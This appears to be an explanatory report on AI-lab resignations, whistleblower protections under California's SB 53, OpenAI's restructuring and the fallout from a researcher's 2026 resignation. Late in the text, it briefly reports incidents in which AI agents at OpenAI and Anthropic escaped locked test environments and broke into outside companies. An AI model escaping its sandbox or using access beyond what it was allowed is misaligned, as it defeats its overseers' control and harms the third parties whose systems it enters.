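SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The model must also do this in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Winshell (2025) says in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened the safeguards.

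Most of the people who resigned publicly would have gained little from SB 53. Leike's complaint about computing power would not obviously count as a specific danger, and Hitzig's about advertising would not count at all. Coxon trained models, so the law probably would not have covered him whatever he reported. SB 53 protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, but not statements to newspapers or on social media. The federal bill has the same limit. Both measures do more to give staff an alternative to resigning publicly than to protect those who do.

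That alternative could still be valuable. Under SB 53, large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report, and send quarterly summaries to officers and directors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticises the law's gaps but credits it with protecting internal reports and making labs tell employees their rights. An employee who wins a retaliation case under the law can also recover legal fees, which makes it easier to find a lawyer.

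Nobody is publicly known to have used SB 53's protections in 2026. This is weak evidence that nobody has, because the law exempts employees' reports from public-records requests. The state Attorney General must publish anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027.

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 showed one limit of SB 53, which does not list outside safety groups among the people to whom staff may report. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI had found disappearing messages turned on in the three researchers' chats with a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but they said they had never given its confidential information to outsiders.

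Constantin also reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman on 29 October to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They also asked him to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. Because they were in the minority party, they could not force him to answer.

Booth (2025), in *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers*, presents SB 53's protections as a response to concerns that employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had raised, and Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law* specifically mentions OpenAI's exit agreements. The link is plausible because Wiener kept the whistleblower terms when he dropped most of SB 1047. But those terms were already in SB 1047's early drafts, before Leike resigned or Vox published its first report. The 2024 departures probably helped the idea survive the veto of SB 1047 and gave its supporters an example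 that was easy to explain.

Several other groups pushed for the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) traces key elements of the law to a report by an expert working group convened by Newsom. Three advocacy organisations sponsored the bill, and an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists Anthropic among its supporters. Anthropic's support made it harder for opponents to argue that no serious lab could accept the rules. Anthropic was founded by a group that left OpenAI in 2020, so that quieter exit may have helped SB 53 as much as the public resignations of 2024 did.

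EU negotiators agreed the text of the AI Act in December 2023 without needing any resignations to prompt them. The act extended the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it.

### OpenAI's restructuring

Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director who had voted to remove Altman, argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that governments had to step in because AI companies' self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit. OpenAI had tried an unusually strong form of self-governance, in which a nonprofit controlled the business and its board had a duty to the mission of benefiting humanity and the power to fire the chief executive. But the board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023 failed within days.

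Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied that an outside law firm's review had found that worries about product safety or security did not drive Altman's removal. If so, the episode was a poor test of whether a board could stop a dangerous product. The old board also explained its decision badly and lost support that a better-prepared board might have kept. But Toner and McCauley's argument doesn't depend on why they fired Altman, because a board that cannot enforce its most important decision is unlikely to win a dispute over a profitable product.

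In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to take control of the business away from the nonprofit, which would receive shares in return. This time, former staff organised against the plan. In April 2025, twelve of them, including Kokotajlo, Saunders, Campbell and Adler, filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They wrote that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit people like them, and that removing that control would betray the mission. Later that month, several former employees joined Hinton, law professors and others in an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan.

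On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. This was the biggest reversal to follow any campaign by former OpenAI staff, and it came within a month of their brief.

The attorneys general deserve most of the credit for keeping OpenAI under nonprofit control. They supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the restructuring, and Delaware's attorney general had been reviewing OpenAI's plans since 2024. A coalition of California nonprofits had also been lobbying for months, and Musk was suing OpenAI and had made a hostile bid for the nonprofit's assets. The former staff added evidence about what OpenAI had told its own employees, which nobody else could supply. This evidence probably strengthened the case, but the officials might well have insisted on nonprofit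 control without it.

The final terms, announced in October 2025, gave the campaigners part of what they wanted. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the directors of the new for-profit company, and its safety committee can still halt a release. OpenAI also made safety commitments to both attorneys general, who can enforce them. But the Foundation owns only about 26% of the company, and investors' profits are no longer capped. The two boards also started with nearly the same members, which may make the Foundation slow to overrule the company.

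Musk's lawsuit did not change those terms. In May 2026, a jury found that he had sued too late and the judge accepted its verdict, so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding promises.

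## Are resignations credible warnings, and would staying inside do more?

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 is the best test so far of whether outsiders can rely on this kind of warning, because it reached far more people than earlier ones and several colleagues responded publicly. Coxon had spent about three years in pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model gains much of its raw ability by learning from enormous amounts of data. So he was helping to build the systems he warned about, and was not safety staff.

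In seven posts on X, he explained that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they did not trust any rival to be careful. He added that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private.

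### What colleagues confirmed

Coxon's claim about what insiders believe has good support. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg. The insiders who backed Leike in 2024, by contrast, spoke only anonymously.

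The belief was already public. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's figure is also a personal estimate. From his reply, the public mainly learned that someone responsible for the problem at a leading lab held this view and would say so under his own name.

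The charge that the labs act irresponsibly has much weaker support. Hubinger said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, as Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*. He was worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, describes his argument more carefully than most coverage did. Coxon said that the labs' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, not that it was fake, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build this technology. He may well be right, but his argument is about the industry's incentives, and his four months inside Anthropic add little to it.

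Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon offered no emails, no examples of leaders ignoring a warning and no project that somebody could shut down. She is right about the evidence, and its absence leaves outsiders with little to check. But departing staff usually remain bound by confidentiality, so Coxon may have had evidence he couldn't share. Forlini also complained that he proposed nothing, which is less fair, because his thread raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models. By November he was arguing for a rule that no more than 5% of AI computing power go to training, enforced by monitoring chips, according to Grayson (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*.

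### Hype and careerism

Sceptics have long suspected that warnings of doom are a kind of advertising, because they imply that the technology is very powerful. Fortune (2026) reports that some people see AI companies' own warnings this way. The journalist Jacob Silverman has likened public resignations to cover letters for the next job. Accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, tend to dismiss the warnings as delusion or profit-seeking.

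The way Coxon announced his exit gave critics some evidence. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's thread appeared, and that three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Critics also alleged links to groups that fund AI safety advocacy, though paddo found the evidence for this weaker. The timing shows that Coxon planned his exit for maximum effect, as people with a message usually do, but this has no bearing on whether his message is true.

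His finances are better evidence of his motives. Anthropic's staff have to stay for six months before their first equity vests, and Coxon left after four (some critics say he was there for only six weeks). The size of his grant has not been published, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so staying another two months would probably have made him a good deal of money. Someone who was mainly looking after his career would have waited. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from inflating Anthropic's valuation. He still holds OpenAI equity, which hype about AI could make more valuable, though the ban he suggested would presumably hurt OpenAI's valuation badly.

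The charge of careerism fits some earlier departures better. Leike joined a direct competitor within weeks, and Sutskever founded one. But careerism explains only part of what happened, since both men could have moved without any dispute over safety. It fits Kokotajlo very poorly, because he was ready to lose so much equity.

Giving up money shows that people are sincere, but not that they are right. Outsiders judging a resignation should care more about whether the complaint is specific and whether people with independent knowledge confirm it. By that standard, Leike's complaint about computing power is still the strongest warning from any of these departures, though Coxon gave up more and had a far bigger audience.

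### Why this warning spread

Coxon's first post got more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg compares this with 6.1 million for Leike's resignation post in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's in February 2026. Coxon made nearly the same argument as Leike and Sharma, who were both more senior in safety work.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that public opinion had changed. It turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Many people who shared Coxon's thread may therefore have been angry at AI companies for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Coxon made a similar point at Stanford, where he said that most of the public opposes AI for the wrong reasons.

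Lichtenberg also draws on the idea of an availability cascade, described by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. When one person voices a fear and others repeat it, it comes to mind more easily and seems more plausible, so still more people repeat it. The process works equally well for true and false claims, so Coxon's enormous view count is no reason to think he was more right than Sharma or Hinton.

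The replies from Hubinger, Marks and Benton deserve more weight than the number of views, because all three knew from the inside what their colleagues at Anthropic believed. Coxon may have made it easier for them to speak. paddo calls this a preference cascade, in which people reveal an opinion they already held once someone else does. It is the closest any of these resignations has come to Hirschman's East German case.

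### What happened by December 2026

Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had tried to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, though he was already working on one before Coxon quit. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that Cruz had joined Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune on a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block dangerous models. That report may be wrong, because paddo's review of the political reaction, published a day later, mentions Cruz's remark but not the bill. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

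President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September that includes independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

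Anthropic's response was more substantial. Four days after the resignation, its chief executive published an essay arguing that labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
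2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But Coxon had said a temporary ban might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he now wanted legislation to include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

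Anthropic did bring in the evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun work and would publish its findings. Six METR employees have desks and equipment at the company, but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The arrangement is a real gain in outside scrutiny, but no law yet requires Anthropic to continue it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already asked whether the industry should police itself at all, especially under a plan from the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares.

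Coxon probably caused little of this. Amodei gave two other reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, in which its AI agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed similar break-outs, that the two companies' disclosures came about a week apart, and that both companies paused some of their tests.

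Anthropic had also been moving in this direction for months. On 4 June it called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It had worked with METR on reviews of its risk reports over the previous year. Four days would have been very little time to design the whole plan. Coxon's thread may have led Anthropic to publish the essay sooner and probably brought it more readers, but Anthropic might well have let the evaluators in without him.

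### The July letter

Six weeks before Coxon left, lab employees made a large collective appeal without resigning. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in late July with more than 1,200 signatures. It warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because competition kept any one company from slowing down, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

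thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count of the early signatures that puts them at about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Leike, who had by then worked at Anthropic for two years. Both companies endorsed the letter. Altman said that OpenAI had even helped to shape its wording.

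The letter brought rival labs to a shared public position on slowing down, which no resignation had done. But the companies could agree easily because the letter asked the government to act and required nothing from them, which also made it a weak check. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, said the letter was "softpedaling" the danger. Coxon's thread was much blunter, partly because he no longer needed his employer's goodwill or a thousand colleagues' agreement on the wording.

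### Whose warnings people hear

Researchers who study AI's present harms have complained for years that the public listens to some insiders and ignores others. Their main example is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020, Google asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models, including their bias and environmental impact, or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for staying, which Google treated as a resignation, though she disputed that. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter supporting her. A few months later, Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had broken its security rules.

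When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said that concerns like Gebru's were less serious than the prospect of machines taking over. Meredith Whittaker, who helped organise protests at Google and now runs the messaging service Signal, criticised him for not standing up for Gebru when it mattered. Other scholars said that reporters gave far more attention to famous men speculating about the future than to women, many of them Black, who had documented existing harms.

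Part of the difference is timing, since Gebru left two years before ChatGPT made AI a widely discussed subject. But the complaint is still reasonable, because her dispute concerned a particular paper and decision, which made it easier to investigate than most later warnings. If legislators and journalists wait for a resignation to go viral, they will tend to hear vague complaints about extinction rather than specific ones about ordinary harms.

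### The risks of speaking up

Staff who stay can keep raising concerns inside the company. But OpenAI's firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 made that look risky. Aschenbrenner, who worked on the Superalignment team, gave his account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He said he had written a memo calling OpenAI's defences against foreign spies badly inadequate, and had shared it with board members after a serious security incident. The company gave him a formal warning and later fired him for leaking. He said the alleged leak was a planning document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers after removing sensitive material. He also said OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of warning him again.

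OpenAI replied that his security concerns had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work. Outsiders can't tell from the public record which account is true. But even a fair chance that his was true gave colleagues a reason to keep quiet. OpenAI's dismissal of three more safety researchers in autumn 2026, also after contact with an outsider, must have strengthened that reason.

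Hubinger and Marks, by contrast, said in public that their employer's technology might kill everyone, and within days their chief executive largely agreed. Because Anthropic was founded on that fear, they probably ran less risk than someone who accuses a lab of a specific failure. Employees can speak up most safely when their views are close to what management already thinks, but that is also when a lab least needs to hear them.

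### Leaving, staying or starting a rival

Many safety staff come from two overlapping movements: rationalists, who gather around the forum LessWrong, and effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Both movements have argued for years about whether to work at frontier labs. Those in favour of staying say that the lab will replace anyone who leaves, probably with someone who worries less. They also argue that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, and that having a cautious person involved might matter a great deal when a lab decides whether to release something dangerous.

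Supporters of leaving reply that safety staff make a reckless company look responsible, and that staff who own a lot of its shares find it hard to judge it fairly. They also argue that safety work can speed up AI by making models more useful, and that no safety advance so far has been worth the acceleration.

Whether staying inside would do more depends a lot on the person's job. When Leike left OpenAI, it lost a leader of its safety research. When Coxon left Anthropic, it lost some of its capacity to build stronger models and almost none of its capacity to make them safe. The case for staying is therefore much weaker for people who train models than for safety staff, who have made most of the public resignations. Coxon urged other employees to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), but no mass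 walkout had followed by December.

Anthropic's founders instead built a competitor. Amodei later said in a talk, transcribed by The Singju Post, that OpenAI's leaders did not seem to be taking the risks seriously, "so we decided to go off and do this on our own". Unhappy OpenAI staff could then move to the new company, as Leike, Schulman and eventually Coxon did. Amodei argues that this puts pressure on the whole industry. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he writes that those companies almost always become more interested in it. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible, because a lab learns exactly what it must change to stop losing people.

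Founding Anthropic created another fast competitor, and Amodei accepts that leading the field also accelerates it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the accusation that Anthropic lobbied to weaken strong AI laws, including their whistleblower protections, and loosened its own safety policy without openly admitting it. Anthropic's later support for SB 53 is evidence against the harshest version of this accusation. Even so, six years after its founders left OpenAI over safety, Coxon left Anthropic because he thought it was caught in the same race.

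Whether safety staff resign or stay, their influence depends on the lab needing them. Coxon said in November that labs "only give lip service to slowing down" to avoid a mass exodus. Though meant as an insult, the remark implies that executives fear losing staff and that this fear affects at least what they say. Employees may lose this bargaining power as research is automated, a fear CNN reported on 16 September. Anthropic had disclosed in June that its AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the company's code. People still direct much of the work, so this does not make the engineers replaceable, but a lab that can do more of its research with fewer people loses less when one of them quits. Coxon told students at Stanford that they had about a year left to contribute at the labs, and "after that, it's all politics for all of us".
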